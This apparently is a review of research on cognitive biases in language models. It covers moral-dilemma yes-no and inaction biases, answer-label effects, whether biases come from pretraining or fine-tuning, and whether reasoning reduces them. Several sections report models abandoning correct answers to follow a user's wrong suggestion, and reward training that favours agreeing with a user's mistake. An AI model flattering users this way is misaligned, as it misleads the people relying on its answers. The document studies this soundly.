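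Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight biases in 45 models. They worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios with blanks, such as one about a craftsman who wants to know the average weight of a tool. A program filled in each scenario's blanks in 25 ways, and the researchers presented each version at five levels of detail, making 27,500 prompts. They ran these prompts on many models and at several temperatures, and analysed over 2.8 million responses. This much repetition gives a very precise measure of a model's behaviour on these scenarios, but the scenarios describe only 20 to 40 basic situations for each bias.

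The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share fell to 39% at 7 billion parameters and 31% at 32 billion, then stayed at 31% at 72 billion.

The average combines very different rates for different biases. GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to fewer than 1% of the questions on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing belief. On framing, the share ranged from 6% for o4-mini to 87% for one of the small Qwen models. Model size made little difference to representativeness, which is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave biased answers to 57% of those questions and the largest to 60%.

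Adding detail to the prompt had mixed effects. It cut the share of biased answers from 28% to 13% on questions testing availability bias, where a vivid memory distorts a judgement of risk. But a little extra context raised the share from 33% to about 42% on questions testing overattribution, where people blame someone's character for what may be due to their circumstances.

The percentages can be used to rank models that answered the same prompts, but not to compare models with people, because no people took the test. A model can also score well above zero without having a bias. In one of the researchers' examples, people start laughing when someone enters a room, and the model has to say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that picked one of the three answers at random would score 67%. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave biased answers to 79%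 of the questions of this type. This may reflect a failure to understand the questions more than a human-like habit of interpretation.

The scoring can also understate bias. Knipper and colleagues classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and counted only the biased ones against the model. A model that avoided the question would therefore look resistant to bias.

Some of the norms are also doubtful. One example involves an electrician and a therapist. One of them wears overalls and boots, the other wears a shirt and dress trousers, and the model has to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in dress trousers as biased because they consider either equally likely, but clothes are evidence of occupation. Suppose that 30% of electricians and 1% of therapists wear overalls, while 10% of electricians and 40% of therapists wear dress trousers.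 The odds that the person in dress trousers is the therapist are (0.30 × 0.40)/(0.01 × 0.10), or 120 to 1. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would also make that person more likely to be the therapist, and a model that answered "it could be either" would be ignoring useful information.

In another example, the choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the researchers count taking the sure 100 as a bias, though many people would call it ordinary caution. Representativeness was among the biases on which the models did worst, so some of the bias the survey recorded may have been sensible judgement.

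### Doing nothing and saying "no"

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 people from a representative US sample and a range of language models answered the same 22 realistic dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

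Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models chose the altruistic option in these dilemmas more often than people did. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, in cases such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models usually endorsed doing nothing in these cases, and did so more often than people did. Dolan reports that this held whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so the models were not simply following rules more strictly.

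A preference for inaction is hard to tell apart from a habit of saying "no". If a model answers "no" to "Do you leave your meeting to help your roommate?", it may favour staying put, or it may answer "no" to most questions. Asking the opposite question as well can separate the two. Call the share of "yes" answers *a* when the question is about acting (leaving the meeting) and *b* when it is about not acting (staying in it). If the answers depended only on the situation, *a* + *b* would equal 1, because a "yes" to one question means a "no" to the other. A total below 1 shows a lean towards "no". The average support for inaction is

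(1 − *a* + *b*)/2,

and a uniform lean towards "no" cancels out of this, because it lowers *a* and *b* by the same amount. In an invented example, a model says "yes" to 20% of questions about acting and to 50% of questions about not acting. The total of 0.70 shows a lean towards "no", while the support for inaction is (0.80 + 0.50)/2, or 65%.

Cheung and colleagues used rewordings of this kind in their second study, which had a preregistered analysis plan and 474 participants (490 in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). The models again favoured inaction more than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded. GPT-4o was an exception in the preprint.

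Doing nothing is sometimes the better choice, so a stricter test for bias toward inaction compares cases where helping others requires a new action with cases where it only requires carrying on as before. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. This suggests the models' apparent altruism in the first study may have been partly a preference for inaction.

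The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The models again showed both biases, but Dolan writes that people showed neither in these everyday cases, so how the models compare with people depends partly on the kind of dilemma. Cheung and colleagues attribute both biases to fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

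The lean towards "no" is a more serious fault than the lean towards inaction, because it can lead a model to advise someone both to leave the meeting and to stay in it, depending on how the question is worded. A model that favours inaction may be applying a moral view that thoughtful people hold, but no moral theory supports contradictory advice. The studies don't measure how far such advice influences the people who receive it, as Maier told Dolan.

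### When the label decides the answer

The lean towards "no" is part of a wider problem. A model's answer can depend on the form of the options as well as their content. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a 2024 study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Each dilemma described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Takemoto concluded that most of the models shared some important human preferences, such as saving people before pets and larger groups before smaller ones.

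Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with a small version of Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". The model's valid answers were now almost always "(B)", and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that picks the same label every time can falsely appear to have moral preferences, which Oh and Demberg traced to the way the original program generated the dilemmas. In about three quarters of those that compared a larger group with a smaller one, "Case 1" favoured the larger group, so a model that habitually answered "Case 1" would look as if it favoured saving more lives. Experimenters who work with people routinely balance the order of the options to avoid this, and experiments with models need the same precaution.

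Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. One of them, the open model OLMo, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time in one version. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B chose the two labels about equally often, but only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across 16 ways of formatting the question. This figure makes its answers seem less stable than they were, because it excludes any answer altered by even one of the 15 changes of format. On average, a single change altered 16% of its answers when the labels were "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they were "(A)" and "(B)". If each change had an independent one-in-five chance of altering an answer, only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, would stay the same throughout.

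How much the format mattered depended on the question. Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one respect, and compared the answers to three prompts: the original, a reformatted version, and the reformatted version with "(A)" and "(B)" labels. Llama 3.1 70B answered inconsistently 16% of the time when choosing between people and pets, 22% when choosing between a larger and a smaller group, and 70% when choosing between men and women. Answering by coin toss would have produced inconsistent answers 75% of the time. When the dilemma was replaced with a simple choice between killing pedestrians and sparing them, the model was right more than 99% of the time with the "Case" labels. The format apparently had the most influence where the model had no firm answer.

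This casts doubt on any moral preference that rests on a single question format, though it doesn't refute Cheung and colleagues, who used different dilemmas and deliberately reworded their questions. A model that leans towards "no" could be favouring the word itself, favouring the option printed second, which is usually "no", or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Reversing the question changes which verdict "no" expresses, but it can't show which of these features is responsible for the lean.

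In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the components of this bias in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Over 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, Huang tested every combination of question wording (approve or oppose), answer order and answer labels. Huang also measured each model's moral position on a graded scale, without a yes-or-no format.

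The form of the answer biased many models, though the biases varied from model to model. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the words and their positions, so a model that strongly favoured one answer was not necessarily expressing moral caution. Several of the newest models looked consistent when Huang reversed the question, but they favoured one kind of verdict, which reordering or relabelling the options couldn't expose. A test that finds no bias in one generation of models may therefore miss a bias in the next.

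Huang also avoided much of the difficulty by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a separate model record it. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and never recorded opposite decisions. The recorded positions also matched the graded scale well, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models' positions on these dilemmas were therefore fairly stable, and the yes-or-no format had distorted them. These results are more favourable than Oh and Demberg's, though Huang's models are also much more capable than most of theirs.

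### Five ways to compare a model with people

The results so far fall into five groups, depending on how an irrelevant factor affects a model's answers compared with people's. Let *h* be the average shift the factor causes in people's answers and *m* the shift it causes in the model's, with positive values for shifts in the direction of the human bias.

| Group | Comparison | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
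| Shared | *m* is close to *h* | Belief bias: models and people both judge arguments better when logic and belief agree |
| Amplified | *m* is larger than *h* | Omission bias in the dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues |
| Absent | *h* is positive, *m* is near zero | The intuitive error on the reflection problems of Hagendorff and colleagues, for ChatGPT-4 |
| Reversed | *h* is positive, *m* is negative | GPT-4's reliance on background frequencies in decoding ciphers, where people tend to neglect such frequencies |
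| Peculiar to models | *h* is near zero, *m* is not | Always choosing "(B)", or answering "no" to a question and to its opposite |

In October 2026 researchers also reported a reversed framing effect, in which models moved the opposite way from people. Models may also respond more strongly than people do to nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes tests on 14 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The models played a text version of a game in which players spend points to uncover hidden prizes before they choose a basket. A player who spends too much on information loses points, so the game has a clear standard of good play, which moral dilemmas lack.

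A bias can appear or disappear between versions of a model. In OpenAI's models, intuitive errors on reflection problems were rare at first, then more common than in people, and then absent. Counting only these errors barely distinguishes GPT-2, which couldn't follow the questions, from ChatGPT-4, which solved them. A bias should therefore count as absent only if the model can also answer a similar question that doesn't invite the intuitive error.

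## Do the biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning or the conversation?

Finished models usually differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so comparing them with each other can't show when a bias arose. Researchers therefore also test base models, which have only been pretrained, and compare them with their fine-tuned versions.

### More bias after fine-tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with fine-tuned ones on three biases. The fine-tuned models had all undergone instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses to them.

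One of the three was belief bias. The researchers compared arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, with arguments of the same form about made-up things called "zint" and "thade".

Another was the decoy effect, in which adding an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. People tend to switch to the $350 phone when offered a third phone that is more expensive and worse than it, even though the third phone gives them no reason to switch.

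The last was the certainty effect. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, but they also tend to choose a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four. If *u* is the value a person places on a sum of money, and winning nothing has a value of zero, the first choice is between 0.20*u*(4000) and 0.25*u*(3000), and the second is between 0.80*u*(4000) and *u*(3000). Multiplying both values by four can't change which is larger, so even a very cautious person should choose the same prize both times.

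For the two choice problems, the bias score is the tempting option's share of answers in the version designed to trigger the bias, minus its share in the control version. For belief bias, the score is accuracy when belief agrees with logic, minus accuracy on arguments about made-up things.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
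| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every fine-tuned model in the table scored higher than its base model, although two of the increases were not statistically reliable (T5's on the certainty effect, and the one from davinci to davinci-002 on valid arguments). The decoy results were mixed. When the decoy favoured the more expensive product, Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.24 after fine-tuning, but T5's fell from 0.02 to −0.18.

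These results seem to point to fine-tuning as the cause, but a base model can also score near zero for bias because it can't do the task. In the decoy tests, the base version of GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Among the GPT-3 models, those that were more accurate on the logic problems also showed more belief bias. Similarly, the intuitive error on reflection problems appeared only in models large enough to follow the question.

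### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, using two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on Tulu-2 and on Flan, a method they call cross-tuning.

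This gave four combinations of base model and instruction data. If biases come from the instruction data, the OLMo and T5 models trained on Tulu-2 should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, the two OLMo models should have similar biases even though their instruction data differ.

The researchers fine-tuned each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. They then measured 32 biases in each of the 12 models, using tests from Malberg and colleagues for 30 of the biases.

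Changing only the seed shifted some biases considerably. Three copies of OLMo, fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Their scores on a general knowledge test differed by only about one percentage point. A researcher who trained only one copy could have reported either a clear status quo bias or a strong preference for change.

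To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues put each model's 32 scores into a list, its bias vector. Two models have similar vectors if they lean the same way, and about as strongly, on most biases. The researchers then grouped the models by base model or by instruction data and calculated how well each grouping fitted the distances between vectors. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is

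(*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is a model's average distance from the other models in its group and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping explains almost nothing.

Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model did reliably better than shuffled labels. With thousands of scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, both groupings beat chance, at 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data. So the instruction data also had an effect, but a weaker one than the base model.

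They also ran a clustering algorithm that had no information about where the models came from. It sorted them by base model, with two exceptions. The pattern appeared again in six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations.

### How strong is the case for pretraining?

A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, meaning that models with the same base were, on average, only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%. The base model therefore explains more of the variation between models than the instruction data does, but most of the variation is explained by neither, and some of it is due to random seeds.

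The fine-tuning was also lighter than usual, which may have made pretraining look more influential. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their copies only partly reproduced the original fine-tuned models. The copies' average bias scores correlated with the originals' at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. On belief bias for valid arguments, the original Flan-T5 scored 0.50, but the three copies averaged 0.10. But the Llama-2 and Mistral models, whose makers had trained the whole network, still grouped by base model.

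"Pretraining" in this experiment means everything about the base model. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the result doesn't show that human errors in the text caused the biases. Testing that would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The cross-tuning trained them only on example answers, not with reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

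### Latent and expressed bias

The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues measured different things, so their seemingly conflicting results could both be right. The 2023 study measured how much bias increased between a base model and its fine-tuned version, while the 2025 study measured which fine-tuned models had similar biases. Fine-tuning could make biases stronger while pretraining determines which biases a model has.

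Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a difference between latent bias, a tendency the model acquires in pretraining, and observed bias, which appears in its answers. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this could work. A base model expresses 10% of its latent bias, and fine-tuning raises this to 80% with dataset X and 60% with dataset Y.

| Model and bias | Latent | Base model | Tuned on X | Tuned on Y |
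| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, anchoring | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model A, framing | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Model B, anchoring | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Model B, framing | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Someone who compared the base models with the tuned ones would correctly conclude that fine-tuning had created the biases. A comparison of the four tuned models would also correctly show that the two versions of A are alike, as are the two versions of B.

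In the 2025 study, the researchers assumed latent bias and did not measure it directly, but their earlier work provides some evidence for it. The base version of Mistral had a certainty effect of only 0.03. When the researchers put a few unrelated examples of choices before the question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, the score rose to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's. The examples contained no information about gambles, so they probably just made it clearer that the task was to make a choice. But the other base models' scores stayed low.

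Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. A user's opinion can be legitimate evidence, but Gemma-2-2b often followed the cue even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong. It chose the suggested option on 71% of these questions, compared with 14% without a cue.

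Gupta and colleagues traced this behaviour to attention heads, the parts of a network that control which earlier tokens influence the current one. They used four kinds of cue, including a fake earlier answer from the model and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. In three of the five models they examined, resetting eight heads to the state they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

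To test whether fine-tuning had built this mechanism, they copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the fine-tuned model. It still followed cues about as often, so those weights did not explain the difference between the two models. They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, it then followed cues at least as often as a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. On questions where a fine-tuned model had followed the cue, adding eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate of following it from 22% to 69%, without any fine-tuning.

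This is what we would expect if the bias was already latent in the base model and a little training as an assistant brought it out. However, most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the same attention heads played only a modest role when models gave free-form answers.

A few months earlier, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had attributed cue-following largely to fine-tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched to the suggested answer on 11 questions, while the fine-tuned version switched on about 5,950. Three other base models also switched far less often than their fine-tuned versions, but a Qwen base model switched more often than its fine-tuned version.

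The later paper suggests a reason for the difference. The earlier comparison gave base and fine-tuned models the same prompts, but base models have had no training in the chat format. In the later tests, four of six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, base models often followed cues, and fine-tuning reduced this tendency in four of the six families. Whether fine-tuning seems to add or remove this bias therefore depends partly on the format of the test.

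### What raters reward

Fine-tuning can also introduce a bias through the people who rate a model's answers. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers raters will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two rewards. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The formula then gives the agreeable answer an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

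Developers usually add a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, the best possible result of training multiplies the original odds of A over B by

e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*) = 1.5^(1/*β*).

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and *β* is 1, the trained model gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. If *β* is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives it 98% of the time. A weak preference among raters can make the model give the same answer almost every time, just as sampling at a low temperature makes the most common answer dominate. The same arithmetic applies to any error that raters share, such as favouring price estimates close to an anchor.

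Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters sometimes preferred agreement and reward models learned this preference. GPT-3's results also fit this explanation, because davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, showed a much stronger certainty effect than davinci-002. But OpenAI didn't publish every difference between the two models, so the feedback may not be the cause. Cheung and colleagues likewise attributed models' preference for inaction in moral dilemmas to chatbot fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether raters had rewarded inaction.

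Reward models, which score a language model's answers, can carry biases because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour to pretraining. Values are different from errors of judgement, but the finding means that pretraining can influence a language model a second time, through the reward model.

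Reinforcement learning may also strengthen a bias without human raters. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final training stage that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Cues had a stronger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically reliable. Rater preferences may have shaped the models earlier, but they can't directly explain an increase at this stage.

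Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a similar increase for a different kind of bias, repeating one answer when many would be valid. When they asked a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B to choose a random popular butterfly, it answered "monarch" all 30 times. They tested 4,442 requests of this type and counted a model as biased on a request if it gave the same answer in more than 65% of runs. To see whether the bias depended on the wording, they put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The model still chose the monarch in 93% of them, but 42, its most common random number, fell from 73% of answers to 13%.

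Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it survives this rewording and shallow if it doesn't. They measured both at each stage of Olmo's training:

| Stage | Deep | Shallow | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| After all reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

The total nearly tripled, but almost all of the increase came from preferences that depended on the wording. The deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer most often, 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. This suggests that, at least in one small model, pretraining set most of the stable preferences, while later training made the model more repetitive in ways that a change of wording could undo.

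### Where an anchor acts

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, studied anchoring in six small models and left instruction-tuned models for later work. The prompts imitated an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Their median estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

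Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, and used these to calculate the average estimate instead of asking the model to write one. This method can detect an anchoring effect too weak to change the most likely answer. Across new questions about other groups of countries, the high anchor usually raised the average estimate. The typical increase was 7 percentage points, less than the 20 points in people, although the questions were different. Anchoring can therefore exist in a model without instruction tuning, which is further evidence that fine-tuning is not the only source of bias.

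He also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. He divided the prompt into four parts, namely the sentence about the wheel, the anchor number, the question comparing the percentage with that number, and the request for an estimate. There are eight ways to include or leave out the other three parts. For each one, he calculated how much adding the anchor changed the logarithm of an answer's probability, and then took the average:

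contribution = (1/8) Σ [log *P*(answer with anchor) − log *P*(answer without anchor)].

The contributions didn't always match the shifts in the estimates. In GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, the high anchor often raised the average estimate but contributed less than the low anchor did. This may be because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 answers. An anchor of 65 could make answers near 65 more likely and answers near 10 less likely, and these changes could cancel out in the average even though the estimate rose.

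Such attribution shows which parts of a prompt matter, but not which parts of the network respond to them. The closest evidence on this comes from the work on multiple-choice cues, in which Gupta and colleagues looked for a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished cases where it followed a cue from cases where it did not. In all five fine-tuned model families, the pattern was clearest between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers.

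In their later paper, Gupta and colleagues tested whether attention in the middle layers affected the answers. They took two pairs of models, each with one model from before the final stage of reinforcement learning and one from after it, and swapped the pair's attention patterns in six of those layers. The swap moved the effect of a user's suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level, so a suggestion apparently gains much of its influence about halfway through the network. A numerical anchor may work differently, because it pulls an estimate along a scale, whereas a suggestion names one of the options.

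### When the user is biased

Most bias tests present a single question with nothing before it, but people usually consult a chatbot in a conversation, and their messages may be biased. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether such messages make a model more biased. They used eight models, most from 2024, and scenarios from the tests of Malberg and colleagues.

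Each model faced the same decision in three conditions. In one, it received only the scenario and the question. In another, the user first sent a neutral message and the model replied. In the third, the user's message showed a bias. Without the neutral message, any change after a biased message could come simply from having a conversation.

The researchers paired each of nine biases in the user's message with each of nine biases in the model's decision, using 300 scenarios per pair. A language model wrote the 24,300 biased messages for these 81 pairs, and three others checked whether each one sounded natural and showed the intended bias. The researchers then compared the average absolute bias scores.

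In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a neutral message therefore raised the score by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, researchers would have seen only the net increase of 0.051 and probably attributed it to the user's bias.

A neutral message raised the bias score in seven of the eight models, by between 0.019 and 0.086, but lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.39 to 0.29. Replacing the neutral message with a biased one reliably lowered the score in five models and reliably raised it only in Claude. Compared with no message, a biased message made six models more biased and Claude less biased, and GPT-4o did not change. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes models resist a bias when it is obvious, but they did not test this explanation.

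The models did not adopt the user's particular bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, biased content changed the score by −0.020 when the user showed the same bias that the decision tested, and by −0.026 when the user showed a different one. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the other models showed no effect of matching biases either. The type of decision mattered more. The planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take, tended to increase regardless of which bias the user showed, while anchoring hardly changed with the content of the message.

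These results are harder to interpret because absolute scores ignore the direction of a shift and rise with random noise. A neutral message might have made the models' errors more human-like, or only made their answers more erratic. The paper also describes its scores inconsistently, once as a continuous scale from −1 to 1 and once as a choice between 0, 0.5 and 1, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their exact size.

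## Does thinking before answering reduce bias?

If a chain of thought works the way deliberation is supposed to work in people, a model that reasons before answering should be less biased than one that answers immediately, and its bias should keep shrinking as the reasoning gets longer. Both predictions are easy to test because researchers can switch reasoning on or off in many models, or limit its length, and leave everything else unchanged.

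### Adding and removing the working

The earliest tests used reflection problems. Hagendorff and colleagues added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each prompt for davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that had given the intuitive error on 80% of their problems. The model then showed its working every time, which it had never done on these problems before.

| davinci-003 | Intuitive error | Correct | Other wrong answer |
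| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering at once | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Told to use algebra | 29% | 28% | 43% |

When the model reasoned before answering, intuitive errors fell by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 23. Other mistakes rose by the remaining 28 points, because the model often chose a poor method or carried out a good one badly. Reasoning removed most of the bias, but the model still got nearly three quarters of the problems wrong.

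The researchers then did the reverse with two ChatGPT models, which normally wrote out their working. They told both to give the shortest possible answer and not to explain it. ChatGPT-3.5 was right about as often as before. ChatGPT-4 made the intuitive error on 10% of problems, up from 0%, and its correct answers fell from 95% to 88%. Writing out its working had helped ChatGPT-4 avoid some intuitive errors, but it could solve most of the problems without doing so.

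A model can also learn to answer correctly right away, as davinci-003 did on the widget problems after two solved examples. It needed seven examples to go from 12% to 92% correct on doubling problems like the lily pad one, and 30 to go from 0% to about 78% on problems like the bat and the ball. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had acquired the same kind of trained intuition.

Reflection problems may now be too easy to show whether reasoning helps. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev answered nine of them 500 times each and was right every time, which left no errors for reasoning to correct. Three were Frederick's original items and three were well-known verbal ones, so Jev may have learned some of the answers from its training data.

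### Bargaining and searching

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines anchoring in price negotiations. One model played a seller and another a buyer, and they negotiated twice over each of 161 items from online listings. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target, as an anchor. In others, they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

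They scored the buyer's result as

*u* = (*m* − *p*)/(*m* − *t*),

where *p* is the agreed price, *t* is the buyer's target price and *m* is the highest price the buyer should accept. A buyer who gets the target price scores 1, one who pays the maximum scores 0, and one who pays more than that has a negative score. The researchers set *m* three tenths of the way down from the seller's target to the buyer's, and did not show it to the models.

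In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530, so *m* was $2,244. GPT-4o, warned about the tactic, agreed to pay $2,400 and scored −0.22. The reasoning model o1, given the same warning, negotiated the price down to $1,950 and scored 0.41.

The averages are less one-sided:

| Buyer | Score with no anchor | Loss from the anchor | Loss when warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
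| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, which its developers built from Qwen2.5, lost less to the anchor, a high opening price, than Qwen2.5 did, and lost nothing when warned. But o1 lost as much to the anchor as GPT-4o did unless it was warned, even though it got better prices than GPT-4o with or without the anchor. Takenami and colleagues conclude that long reasoning reduces anchoring, but only three of their four comparisons support this.

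The models in each pair also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a seller's opening price may reveal something about what the seller will accept, so some movement towards it could be sensible.

Another result in favour of reasoning concerns position bias, the tendency to overlook information because of where it appears. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents and questions that needed facts from two of them. One question was which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born in. One document gave his home town as Eldon, Missouri, and another placed Eldon in Miller County. The answer, Miller County, doesn't depend on the order of the documents.

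They ran the same small open model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off. To find out how much the model was missing, they also measured how much its accuracy rose when they told it which two documents to use. The figures below are for 1,246 questions based on Wikipedia.

| Position of both documents | Gain from the hint, thinking off | Gain from the hint, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
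| Middle | 8.6 points | 5.3 points |
| End | 8.3 points | 4.8 points |

Without thinking, the hint was worth about 5.5 points more in the middle or at the end than at the beginning, compared with about 2.5 points more with thinking. By these figures, thinking roughly halved position bias, though Zhang and colleagues write that thinking models override it. Thinking also made the model write about six times as much text on their other set of questions.

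### Thirty decisions and a limit on thinking

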